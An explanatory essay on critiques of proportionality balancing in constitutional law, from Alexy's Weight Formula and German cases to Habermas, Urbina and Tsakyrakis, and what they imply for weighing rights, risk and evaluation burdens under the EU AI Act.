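# Critiques of proportionality balancing and what they imply for AI regulation

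## How the proportionality test works and where AI law uses it

Few constitutional rights are absolute, and courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit one, for example by restricting speech, trade or privacy. To pass, a measure must pursue a legitimate aim, help to achieve that aim (suitability), be the mildest measure that would work as well (necessity), and do enough good to justify the harm to the right (balancing, or proportionality in the narrow sense). According to *Between Rights, Interests, and Risk* (Czarnocki, 2024), most modern Western constitutions contain the principle, as do international human rights law and EU law. It now also shapes the EU's rules on AI.

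Much of the method comes from Germany. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court decided the case of Lüth, who had called for a boycott of films by Veit Harlan, the most prominent film director of the Nazi period. A Hamburg court had forbidden the appeal under the civil code. The constitutional judges held that a court had to weigh freedom of expression against the interests on the other side, as well as check whether the civil code covered the case, and Lüth won on that weighing. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy has built the best-known theory of this weighing, and *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (Alexy 2003) starts from the Lüth decision. Critics who call the weighing irrational, or say that it weakens rights, are usually responding to Alexy's version.

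### The four steps in the tobacco-warning case

A 1991 German regulation required cigarette makers to print one of two warnings on each packet, alternating between a warning that smoking causes cancer and one that it causes heart and vascular disease. Each warning had to begin with the words "the EC health ministers". Five tobacco companies complained that this duty violated their constitutional rights, but the Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in *Warnhinweise für Tabakerzeugnisse* (1997).

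The judges first had to settle which right was at stake. The companies relied on freedom of expression, among other rights, arguing that the state was making them spread an opinion they rejected. The court disagreed because the warning clearly came from the ministers, and the companies' own survey had found that about 90% of smokers thought the manufacturers had nothing to do with its content. The rule therefore affected only freedom of occupation, the freedom to carry on a trade. This choice arguably decided part of the proportionality analysis in advance, because a line of print burdens the sale of cigarettes much less than forced speech burdens a speaker.

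Protecting consumers' health was plainly a legitimate aim. The court cited a finding that smoking killed more people than road accidents, AIDS, alcohol, illegal drugs, murder and suicide combined. Suitability was less obvious, because German cigarette consumption rose by about 3% in 1994 even though packets already carried a general warning. But the court left the forecast largely to the legislature and found it enough that warnings might prevent a larger rise.

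On necessity, the question was whether a gentler rule would protect smokers equally well. The companies pointed to the law on hazardous substances, which used the softer wording "can cause cancer". But that law also required a skull and crossbones and the word "toxic", so it was harsher overall. Banning advertising or vending machines would also have been harsher.

The court dealt with the last step, balancing, in three sentences. It reasoned that the companies could keep advertising and selling, and that the warning only gave buyers medical knowledge everyone ought to have anyway. The burden was "obviously" one the state could expect the companies to bear. In Alexy's terms, the warning interfered only lightly with freedom of occupation and had a weighty health reason behind it, whereas a total ban on tobacco would have been a serious interference.

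The grades come from Alexy and do not appear in the court's three sentences. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* takes this doubt much further, arguing that his theory fits the German case law only in part and does not suit the decisions in which the court strikes down a statute. If that is right, an objection to Alexy's scheme does not automatically apply to what German judges do.

The tobacco rule passed every step, but Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* describes two rules that failed. One required everyone who wanted a hunting licence to take a shooting test, including people who only wanted to hunt with falcons. The law was unsuitable because a shooting test does nothing for falconry. The other banned Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice, because shoppers might take them for chocolate. It failed on necessity, since a label would have protected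 shoppers just as well. The judges could decide both cases without weighing the importance of falconry or puffed rice against anything else. Alexy describes suitability and necessity as a search for Pareto improvements, changes that make one side better off and the other no worse. Balancing begins when no such change is left and somebody has to be worse off.

### The Law of Balancing and the Weight Formula

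Alexy's rule for this last step, the Law of Balancing, is that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. A court grades the damage to the right and the importance of the competing aim, then compares the two. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) defines importance as the damage the competing aim would suffer if the state did not act. In the cigarette example, the court therefore compares the actual damage the warnings do to cigarette makers with the hypothetical damage that leaving them off would do to public health.

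Alexy then writes the comparison as a quotient, the Weight Formula:

$$W_{i,j} = \frac{W_i \cdot I_i \cdot R_i}{W_j \cdot I_j \cdot R_j}$$

The top line belongs to the right and the bottom line to the aim that competes with it. On each side:

- $W$ is the abstract weight, how much the principle counts apart from any particular case. The right to life counts for more than general freedom of action, for example. Often the two weights are equal and cancel out.
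- $I$ is the intensity of the interference, real on the top line and hypothetical on the bottom.
- $R$ is the reliability of the premises. In 2003 Alexy meant factual assumptions about what the measure would do; later versions of the formula also cover normative premises.

Abstract weight and intensity each take the value 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Reliability is 1 if the premises are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible, and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure stands. If it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate, and the legislature has discretion over whether to adopt the measure.

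If the abstract weights are equal and the premises are certain, the tobacco warnings score 1/4, which is below 1. A total ban would score 4/4 on the same assumptions, and parliament would be free under the constitution to choose whether to impose it.

The values double at each step because Alexy wants the protection of a right to grow faster than the interference with it. The effect is clearest on a finer scale with nine grades. If someone were imprisoned for life for throwing a cigar stub into the street, doubling would give the prisoner's freedom a concrete weight of 256. Numbering the grades from 1 to 9 and subtracting would give it a weight of 8.

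Alexy accounts for reliability with a second law, which says that the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain its premises must be. He illustrates it with the German court's decision on cannabis. The legislature believed that only a criminal ban would protect public health. The court called this belief "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2, and upheld the ban. From this, Alexy can infer a grade for the interference with liberty that the judges never stated. If the danger to health was serious, the highest grade, the denominator is 4 × 1/2 = 2. A serious interference with liberty would then have given 4/2 = 2, and the ban would have fallen, so the interference can have been moderate at most.

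The effect is stronger one step further down the scale, where the premises behind a measure are merely not evidently false. Even a serious danger then supports no more than a light interference, since 4 × 1/4 = 1. This matters for AI because some of the gravest predicted harms are also among the least certain.

Each number in Alexy's formula stands for a claim that somebody has to argue for, such as "this interference with freedom of expression is serious". The numbers are not measurements, and Alexy does not present them as such. He keeps the scale coarse because lawyers can argue about whether an interference is serious or moderate, but nobody could defend the claim that it is "seriously slightly moderate". The formula therefore determines which judgments a court must make and how they combine, but not what those judgments should be.

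### Two uses of proportionality in EU law

EU law puts the principle to two uses, and they are easy to confuse because the vocabulary is the same.

One use of the test is to review limits on rights, as in the German cases. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52* reproduces with the official explanations, requires any limit on a Charter right to have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. A proportionate limit must be necessary and genuinely serve the general interest or the rights of others. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), which Czarnocki discusses, the EU's Court of Justice used this review to strike down a directive that made service providers store data about people's electronic communications for the sake of national security and the fight against terrorism. The court held that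 covering everyone without distinction went beyond what was strictly necessary. Courts would apply the same test to a law that let the police analyse such data with AI.

The other use limits the burden of regulation, and it protects whoever has to comply. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union bars the EU from doing more than the aims of the Treaties require. A protocol to the Treaties adds that lawmakers must keep financial and administrative burdens low and commensurate with the objective. In recital 26 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, the legislature invokes proportionality in this sense to explain why the Act ties the strictness of its rules to the level of risk. The result is four tiers:

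| Risk tier | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the practice |
| High (for example, many systems used in hiring, education, credit or policing) | Allows the system on the market subject to requirements such as risk management and human oversight |
| Limited | Requires transparency |
| Minimal | Adds almost no duties |

General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules, with extra duties for the most advanced. A July 2026 amendment kept the risk-based approach, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Part of the reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that companies should have the technical standards before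 the requirements bind them. This reason concerns the burden on companies and does not depend on a changed view of the risks.

The tiers also change who does the weighing. As Czarnocki points out, the legislature has already struck the balance in the AI Act's bans, so a court only has to decide whether a given practice falls under one. Other parts of EU digital law contain principles that judges must still weigh case by case. Where the law requires companies to assess and manage their own risks, private parties do some of the balancing, and people affected can use their rights to challenge the result.

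Both uses can arise in a single dispute. The tobacco companies invoked a fundamental right against a labelling rule, and an AI company could likewise argue that a duty to test its models limits its freedom to conduct a business. But the interests being weighed usually differ. A person under surveillance is defending privacy, while a company that objects to a testing requirement is mostly defending money, time and trade secrets. A criticism that seriously weakens the case for one use may therefore matter little for the other.

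### How much testing may a regulator demand?

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, but it does not specify how much evaluation is enough. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) try to answer that question with the proportionality test. The article, published in *Science*, grew out of workshops convened by the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Nine of the article's 22 authors work at the Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

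They define a suitable evaluation as one that provides at least a minimum of information about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to the risk, rigorous as a measurement, and sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's performance. An evaluation that every model passes, or every model fails, provides little information.

An evaluation is necessary for the level of effectiveness it reaches if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. Burden includes the computing power, time and staff the evaluation takes, and how far it intrudes on the developer's business, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of a model. Mougan and colleagues plot burden against effectiveness. Each method of evaluation is a curve, and each point on it is one way of running that method, for example with more samples or better tools for the model. The necessary evaluations lie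 on the outer edge, the Pareto frontier, where more effectiveness always means more burden. Balancing then means picking a point on that frontier.

Their worked example is a malicious user who employs a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing methods test for this ability:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model code segments that contain deliberately planted flaws. It is cheap to run. A model that fails even with this much help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger.
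- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. Evaluators have to set up several systems, and running it takes more computing power.
- CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the strongest statistical guarantees. It also appears to be the most expensive.

All three are necessary, because each can reach some level of effectiveness that neither of the others can reach with less burden, so each occupies part of the frontier. Necessity only rules out wasted burden. It decided the puffed-rice case because a label protected shoppers just as well as a ban. Here the less burdensome test provides less information, so the regulator has to decide how much extra information is worth how much extra burden.

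For that decision, Mougan and colleagues suggest that the regulator consider the current estimate of the model's risk, the confidence that estimate warrants, and the developer's size and capacity. They give no formula for weighing these. The regulator could also proceed in stages, starting with HonestCyberEval and moving to BountyBench or CyberGym if the early results are worrying or inconclusive. The advantage of staging is that heavy burdens fall only on models that have given some cause for concern, but the regulator must still decide when to stop. Mougan and colleagues write that reaching adequate confidence in the risk estimate should carry considerable weight. They base this on the precautionary principle, which holds that protective measures need not wait for full scientific certainty. Deciding what counts as adequate again requires judgment.

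They acknowledge that choosing the right balance "requires a scientifically grounded normative judgment" and call the weighing of information against burden an open challenge. The earlier necessity step requires a similar judgment, because when the evidence does not show whether two evaluations are equally informative, someone has to decide whether the remaining difference matters. Better measurement would narrow the range of these decisions, but someone would still have to choose the point on the frontier.

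In practice the choice would fall mostly to the AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment expanded the Office's enforcement role. According to Mougan and colleagues, a measure fails the balancing step under EU law only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. Regulators also have some discretion over complex technical assessments that a court would be no better placed to make in hindsight. A developer who thought CyberGym excessive would therefore have to show that its burden clearly outweighed its benefit, and could not win just by arguing that BountyBench was the more sensible choice.

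## Whether balancing is rational: Habermas and incommensurability

The Weight Formula is useful only if courts can rationally make the judgments it requires. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that balancing has no rational basis, and Alexy wrote *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* in reply.

Habermas objects that balancing destroys the strict priority of rights over policy goals. He sees a right as a binding norm, which the state may not trade away for other goods. If a court treats free expression as one value among several, a useful enough policy can outweigh it, and the "fire wall" between rights and policy collapses. He also objects that judges have no rational standards for the weighing, so they do it "arbitrarily or unreflectively", following whatever ranking of values is customary.

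Habermas's other objection is that weighing values can produce a result but cannot justify it. When a court applies a norm, its decision is right or wrong, and people can argue about which. When it weighs values, he thinks, its judgment only reflects, more or less adequately, how a particular community lives and what it cares about. Alexy considers this objection at least as serious as the first, because he holds that law always involves a claim to correctness. If Habermas were right, some fifty years of German constitutional law would rest on a mistake.

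### Alexy's reply: the *Titanic* case

Alexy replies by examining how judges balance. He picks a case in which costs and probabilities played no real role, since a sceptic could say the tobacco case was easy because health risks can be counted.

The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A Düsseldorf court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 Deutschmarks. *Titanic* complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which weighed freedom of expression against the officer's personality right. This right protects a person's dignity and standing.

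The judges graded the award of damages as a serious interference with free expression, because it could make the magazine's staff less willing to go on working as they had. They then graded the two insults separately. "Born Murderer" belonged to a running joke in which *Titanic* gave several people invented birth names, including "born Citizen" for Richard von Weizsäcker, then Federal President. The judges therefore graded the harm to the officer as moderate at most, which made damages for that phrase disproportionate. They graded the harm from "cripple" as serious, because people now understand it as humiliating to call a severely disabled person that. Since the interference was serious on both sides, they let the damages for "cripple" stand.

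Alexy infers from this that an interference with a right is disproportionate unless omitting it would interfere at least as intensely with another principle. This rule rebuilds part of the fire wall, since a mildly useful policy can never justify a serious interference. But a sufficiently important policy still can, so rights do not regain the strict priority Habermas wanted.

The case is a better answer to the charge of irrationality. The judges gave reasons for each grade, and a critic could contest those reasons, for instance by arguing that readers would have missed the joke. That is ordinary legal argument, in which some answers are better than others. But balancing also requires comparing the two sides, and the judges' reasons cover only how much each side suffers. They don't explain why a serious loss of free expression should count as equal to a serious humiliation, beyond the fact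 that both are called serious.

### Lines, rocks and houses

The incommensurability objection targets this comparison. US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia gave its best-known version in 1988, when he compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". *La racionalidad de la ponderación ante la objeción de «inconmensurabilidad»* (Machín Mezher, 2026) cites three US Supreme Court justices who relied on the objection in 2023 and Lord Leggatt of the UK Supreme Court, who endorsed it in 2025. All four were in the minority on the point.

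The legal scholar Francisco Urbina gives the most detailed version of the objection in a 2017 book, which Mathews reviews in *Rights in the Balance*. Urbina defines two things as incommensurable with respect to a property if nobody can judge whether one has more, less, or the same amount of it as the other. This is a stronger claim than saying that no unit of measurement exists.

Urbina's example is a buyer who wants a house that is both large and pretty but must choose between a large ugly one and a small pretty one. Neither size nor beauty is a form of the other. According to Urbina, no third property captures everything that matters about both, and "best house overall" only restates the problem. The buyer has a reason to choose each house, so neither choice is irrational, but comparing the houses gives no conclusive reason to choose one over the other. Something else could settle the matter,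 such as a promise to the buyer's mother to buy the family home.

The same problem arises in court over a British immigration rule that raised the minimum age for a marriage visa from 18 to 21. The government wanted to deter forced marriages, but the rule also kept apart young couples who had married freely. To balance the two, a court would have to decide how many forced marriages the rule must prevent to make up for the burden on thousands of those couples. The court can find out how many people are in each group and how badly each suffers, but Urbina argues that it has no way to get from those findings to an answer. He also argues that Alexy's appeal to the constitution as a common point of view doesn't help, because the constitution protects both values and so creates the conflict.

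### Can people compare what they cannot measure?

The standard reply comes from Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a constitutional theorist who defends balancing. He uses "incommensurable" in a narrower sense than Urbina, to mean that two things share no scale of units. Things can be incommensurable in that sense and still comparable. A court weighing health against commercial freedom only needs to know which matters more in the case before it, not by how many units.

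This answers Scalia but does not quite answer Urbina, whose definition rules out ranking as well as measuring. For Urbina, even if a measure achieves a lot of one value and sacrifices only a little of another, that is not a conclusive reason to adopt it, because what is good about one value is different from what is good about the other.

Mathews thinks this demands too much of a reason. A buyer might say that one house is only slightly less attractive than another but has twice as many bedrooms. Most people would accept that as a good reason for choosing it, but Urbina's account can't count it as one. Urbina replies that common-sense intuitions can be wrong, but Mathews also has an argument that doesn't rest on intuition. Beauty has parts that share no common measure. For example, one house may have better-proportioned rooms and the other a nicer colour of paint. If irreducible parts rule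 out an overall comparison, nobody can say which house is prettier, yet Urbina's example depends on one being prettier. Fault, desert and justice are plausibly composite in the same way, so the objection would also rule out much ordinary legal reasoning.

A harder problem for da Silva's side is that some choices seem impossible to rank. The philosopher Ruth Chang asks us to compare a career in law with one in philosophy, supposing that neither is better. If they were equal, paying the lawyer ten dollars more would make law the better career, but it doesn't. One conclusion is that the careers are incomparable. Chang instead proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Two options on a par are comparable and similar in value, but a small improvement to one does not make it the better choice. Some legal scholars have used the idea to attack balancing and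 others to reformulate it. Parity matters for Alexy's scheme because he treats a stalemate as equality. If the two sides are on a par instead, a slightly heavier interference may not resolve the stalemate.

Machín Mezher accepts that such cases are comparable but doubts that they need a fourth relation. He describes a student choosing between a teacher who explains well and one who marks generously. Neither seems better at first. The student then spells out what each quality consists of and scores the teachers on four equally important points, such as how well past students understood the material and how long they had to study for a good mark. The generous marker wins by 19.8 points to 18.45 out of 40. The apparent parity was rough equality between options the student had described too vaguely.

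The example works because the student is free to decide what counts and how much, but a judge does not, or should not, have that freedom. Machín Mezher recognises this limit. He holds that the incommensurability objection fails as a charge of irrationality, because people can compare irreducible values once they have specified the criteria. But a judge is supposed to take those criteria from the constitution, which often reproduces the disagreement the judge has to settle. Machín Mezher likens this to looking through broken glasses. Except in fairly clear cases, judges may end up drawing the criteria from their own values, which is a danger to the rule of law.

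The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes strong from weak incommensurability. Under strong incommensurability, the options cannot be ranked. Under weak incommensurability, they can be ranked, but the smallest amount of one value outranks any amount of the other. Urbina gives an example that fits the weak form. Nobody may carry out a lethal experiment on a person without consent, however much knowledge it would produce. Urbina says that a moral principle settles this case without any comparison of life with knowledge. Machín Mezher answers that a duty can only be decisive if respecting life matters more than the knowledge, which is a comparison.

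Whoever is right, the distinction between weak and strong incommensurability shows a tension between the critics. Habermas wants rights to come before policy goals, which is close to weak incommensurability. Strong incommensurability doesn't support his view, because if nobody can rank free expression and public safety, nobody can rank free expression first. A critic who relies on strong incommensurability needs a separate argument for the priority of rights.

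### What happens if the numbers change

Judges may be able to rank interferences as light, moderate or serious, but the Weight Formula also assigns numbers to these ranks, then multiplies and divides them. Niels Petersen, in *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality*, objects that a ranking does not support this arithmetic. A moderate interference is worse than a light one, but nothing shows that it is twice as bad. Petersen says Alexy could equally have used 1, 10 and 15 instead of 1, 2 and 4.

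Suppose a measure interferes moderately with a right of moderate abstract weight, and serves an aim that has light abstract weight but serious importance in the case. If the premises on both sides are certain, Alexy's values give 2 × 2 = 4 for the right and 1 × 4 = 4 for the aim. That is a stalemate, so the legislature may go ahead. Petersen's values give 10 × 10 = 100 for the right and 1 × 15 = 15 for the aim, so the measure is unconstitutional.

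Alexy has a partial defence, because his reason for doubling the values requires steps that widen, and the second step on Petersen's scale is smaller than the first. But many scales besides Alexy's have widening steps, and they can produce opposite results. On a scale of 1, 3 and 7, the right wins by 9 to 7, while on a scale of 1, 2 and 5, it loses by 4 to 5.

The choice also affects how far a government may act on uncertain evidence. The last two columns below show the heaviest interference that a serious danger can justify when the evidence for the danger is weaker, assuming equal abstract weights and certainty about the harm to the right.

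| Values for light, moderate, serious | Moderate × moderate against light × serious | Danger plausible (reliability 1/2) | Danger not evidently false (reliability 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 to 4 | Moderate | Light |
| 1, 10, 15 | 100 to 15 | Light | Light |
| 1, 5, 25 | 25 to 25 | Moderate | Moderate |

On Petersen's scale, the German cannabis ban would have failed if it interfered moderately with liberty. On a scale of 1, 5 and 25, which grows by a constant factor as Alexy's does, a serious danger would support a moderate interference, not only a light one, even if the claim that the danger exists were merely not evidently false. The choice of scale could therefore decide whether a law aimed at a grave but poorly understood risk is upheld.

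The criticism does limited damage to balancing. If the two sides differ only in intensity, any increasing scale gives the same answer, so the results in the tobacco and *Titanic* cases don't change. Petersen himself says that the criticism leaves balancing as such intact and only removes an illusion of precision. But when a grave harm is unlikely, or a weighty right suffers a light interference, the factors favour different sides, and the ranking alone doesn't determine which side should prevail.

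### What experts do when they balance

Two experiments have tested whether trained people manage to make rational comparisons, a question philosophers can leave aside when they argue about whether such comparisons are possible. Both experiments concern military force, where feelings are strong and the law differs from ordinary constitutional review, so their results may not apply to other fields.

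*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports on 331 Israeli legal experts, about half of them master's students in law and the rest lawyers in public or private practice. Each read one of 16 randomly assigned versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza, which combined four versions of the plan's goal with four levels of risk to rights. Participants answered a question on each step of the proportionality test and then gave an overall judgment. They also placed themselves on a political scale, which in Israel runs from hawks to doves on the conflict with the Arabs.

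Changing the facts shifted the experts' judgments in the direction the law implies. Experts were 20 percentage points more likely to call the plan proportionate when its goal was preventive instead of punitive, and about 24 points more likely when the target was outside a built-up area, where bystanders were at less risk. Some details that should matter had no clear effect, including the severity of the attack that the killing would prevent.

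Participants' politics was also strongly associated with the result. The probability of finding a plan proportionate was 90.9% among hawks, 78.1% in the centre and 52.1% among doves. Hawks and doves responded to the facts in much the same way, but from different baseline rates of approval. Counting a plan as proportionate only if it passed every step of the test lowered the approval rate without shrinking the political gap. This is only weak evidence against the structured test, because every participant answered all the questions, even where the researchers analysed the final answer on its own.

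The researchers take the shared response to facts as a sign that incommensurability is less serious in practice than critics fear. This seems too generous. An expert who judges a plan better because it endangers fewer bystanders only has to compare one risk to bystanders with another, which Urbina would accept. It is harder to judge how much risk to bystanders a given military goal can justify, and hawks and doves disagreed about that. Their disagreement suggests that legal training and a shared test don't lead people to a right answer, though it doesn't prove that there isn't one.

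In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues studied the rule of international law that forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. This rule is close to a pure balancing test. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. They judged reliability by three criteria: sensitivity to the relevant factors, agreement among experts, and resistance to bias.

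Unlike the laypeople, the academics and officers responded to the factors that matter. But neither group reached reasonable agreement, and Statman and colleagues think this casts doubt on how well the rule protects civilians, even when armies try to follow it. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute that the team had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths, "but they couldn't". A court that only sorts harms into three grades might see less disagreement than researchers who look for a number. Still, the pattern resembles the Israeli one, in that experts agree on which factors matter but not on how much weight to give them.

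### Putting a number on a risk to a right

The AI Act seems to require a numerical estimate of risks to fundamental rights, because it defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and it covers harms to those rights. But in its 2021 impact assessment for the Act, the European Commission said it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that quantification and the protection of rights are compatible.

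They point out that courts already put a monetary value on some violations. In *Bindl*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent to a third country. For rights that can't sensibly be measured in money, such as freedom of expression, they suggest a coarse scale of severity and cite Alexy's as a model. They also propose inferring relative weights from past decisions. If courts repeatedly prefer one interest to a second and the second to a third, their decisions imply a ranking of the three.

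Ranking harms by severity is not enough for every use they have in mind. The most familiar way to combine probability and severity is expected risk, which multiplies the two for each possible harm and adds up the results. Suppose one hiring system has a 60% chance of causing a moderate interference with a right and another has a 20% chance of causing a serious one. If light, moderate and serious interferences count as 1, 2 and 4, the first system is riskier, by 1.2 to 0.8. If they count as 1, 5 and 25, the second is riskier, by 5 to 3. Petersen's criticism of the Weight Formula therefore applies unchanged. Adding a harm to privacy to a harm to a fair trial also raises Urbina's problem.

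Gasiola and colleagues do not rely on expected risk alone, partly because an extreme but improbable harm can then count as minimal. They read the AI Act as putting severity first, so that a regulator considers probability only if the possible harm is grave enough to matter. For example, the ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, which has exceptions, is based on how severe the intrusion is. This procedure largely avoids the objection about scales, because it needs only a threshold for severity and does not multiply severity by probability. Someone must still decide that a grave harm to privacy and a grave harm to a fair trial deserve the same treatment, but a legislature can do that openly and in advance.

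The objection also applies to the fuller method they recommend, which weighs expected risk against the benefits of the system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. That method would have to measure privacy, medical benefit and compliance costs on a single scale.

Probability is also less certain than it looks. A chatbot with a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm in any conversation has about a 63% chance of doing harm at least once in a million independent conversations. A company could make the risk seem negligible by reporting only the first figure. It could also collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call such manoeuvres "risk hacking". They are a real possibility because the Act lets companies assess for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list poses a significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues advise requiring estimates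 under several definitions of probability, which would make a convenient choice easier to spot. Companies could still manipulate the severity scale in the same way, and the Commission has not yet published a method for calculating either probability or severity.

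## Whether balancing weakens rights: Tsakyrakis, Webber and Urbina

Some critics would object to balancing even if judges could weigh rights against other interests consistently and agreed on the results. They argue that a right may not protect people very much if it has to outweigh competing interests every time it matters. The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis made this argument in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), and his examples include two blasphemy cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

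### Two blasphemy cases

*Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994) concerned a small cinema in Innsbruck that planned to show a satirical film portraying God as senile and Jesus as a fool. The cinema announced the subject in advance, charged for entry and admitted nobody under 17, so people were unlikely to see the film by accident. The Austrian authorities seized the film before the first public showing. The European Court of Human Rights weighed the cinema's freedom of expression against a right of believers not to be insulted in their religious feelings. Most people in the region were Catholic, and the court accepted that the authorities had acted to keep the religious peace. It found, by six votes to three, no violation of the cinema's freedom of expression.

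*İ.A. v. Turkey* (2005) concerned the publisher of a novel with a passage that insulted the Prophet Muhammad. A Turkish court convicted him of blasphemy and converted his prison sentence into a fine worth about sixteen dollars. The European judges again found no violation, by four votes to three. They noted that the authorities had not seized the book, and they called such a small fine proportionate.

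Tsakyrakis blames what he calls definitional generosity, the practice of defining protected interests so broadly that almost anything people want can be weighed. The judges counted the feelings of Austrian Catholics as part of freedom of religion, although the film stopped nobody from practising a religion. They then only had to decide how much weight to give those feelings.

He thinks they should not have weighed anything. In his view, some justifications for restricting a right are incompatible with recognising it. Freedom of expression exists largely to protect speech that other people dislike, so their dislike is an excluded reason, which cannot count in favour of restricting speech however strong it is.

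The Weight Formula shows why it matters whether a reason is excluded or merely weak. The lowest grade on Alexy's scale is 1, so every interest that enters the formula has some weight. A sixteen-dollar fine is presumably a light interference, graded 1. Even a light offence to believers is also graded 1, so if the abstract weights are equal and the premises are certain, the result is 1/1. This is a stalemate, and the state may impose the fine.

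One reply is to give rights extra weight against public interests. Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, who defend proportionality, describe rights as weak trumps, which a strong enough public interest can still defeat. The formula could reflect this in its abstract weights. If free expression gets 4 and religious feelings get 1, a light offence gives a result of 4 and no longer justifies the fine. But a serious offence gives (4 × 1)/(1 × 4) = 1, and the fine stands again. The right would then protect a speaker less the more offended the majority was, which is what Tsakyrakis wants to rule out.

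### Can the test exclude bad reasons?

Kai Möller, a constitutional theorist at the London School of Economics, gives a better reply. In *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics* (2012), he points out that the test can already exclude some reasons, because its first step requires a legitimate aim. The judges in the Austrian case could have held that protecting Catholics from the mere existence of a film shown to willing adults is not a legitimate aim, and Möller thinks this would probably have been correct. Tsakyrakis has therefore found a bad judgment, or at most a bad version of the test, but to refute the test itself he would have to refute its best version.

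The constitutional scholar Madhav Khosla gives a similar answer in *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review*, on the blog Law and Other Things. He agrees that some kinds of balancing are objectionable but denies that proportionality requires them. He does accept Tsakyrakis's warning that courts shouldn't treat the separate steps of the test as a farce.

Möller is right about the structure of the test, but the phrase "legitimate aim" doesn't specify which reasons a court should exclude, and he offers no theory for identifying them. An excluded reason can also still influence the result if another aim depends on it. Möller discusses *Smith and Grady v. United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British policy of dismissing gay soldiers. He agrees with the legal theorist Mattias Kumm that disapproval of homosexuality cannot count as a legitimate aim.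 Yet he accepts the aim of avoiding tensions between straight and gay soldiers, which might damage morale and fighting power. Those tensions came largely from the same disapproval. In the Austrian case, a court that excluded religious offence could likewise have let it back in as a concern for religious peace. To exclude a reason effectively, a court also has to check whether more respectable aims depend on it.

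### Does the test hide the moral argument?

Tsakyrakis accepts that rights conflict with other rights and interests, and that courts must make moral judgments about which has priority. He objects that the proportionality test "pretends to be objective, neutral", which lets judges reach a moral conclusion without defending it. Few measures are irrational enough to fail the early steps, so the decision usually depends on balancing, where the reasoning is often too short to show what each consideration contributed. The German court's three sentences on tobacco warnings are an example. In a later article, *Total Freedom*, he suggests that judges like the test because it relieves their anxiety about their own legitimacy, but he still thinks we would be better off without it.

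The constitutional theorist Grégoire Webber makes the same complaint in *Proportionality, balancing, and the cult of constitutional rights scholarship* (2010), writing that the principle "conceals more than it reveals" about how people reason with rights. He also notes that most constitutions mention neither proportionality nor balancing. Czarnocki's claim that most modern Western constitutions contain the principle is compatible with this only if judges and scholars have read it into them.

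Möller answers that critics have taken the metaphor of scales too literally. In "interest balancing", a court measures two interests and compares the amounts. In "balancing as reasoning", the court makes a moral argument about which interest should take priority, and that argument may have nothing to do with amounts. For example, a state may not kill one randomly chosen person to save five others with that person's organs. Möller would call the killing disproportionate because nobody may demand such a sacrifice of the one, even though the lives are on a common scale and five is more than one.

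Möller uses the case of Diane Pretty to explain why a court needs the test if it could just make the moral argument. Pretty had motor neurone disease and wanted her husband to be able to help her die without committing a crime. Someone who simply thought hard about the British ban on assisted suicide would collect the possible reasons for it and reject the bad ones, such as an appeal to the will of God. They would then ask whether legal assistance would lead to the killing of vulnerable people, and whether a safeguard such as a doctor's involvement could prevent that. If not, they would have to decide whose interests came first. These are the steps of the proportionality test in order, so judges who use it don't have to work out the structure of the argument in each case.

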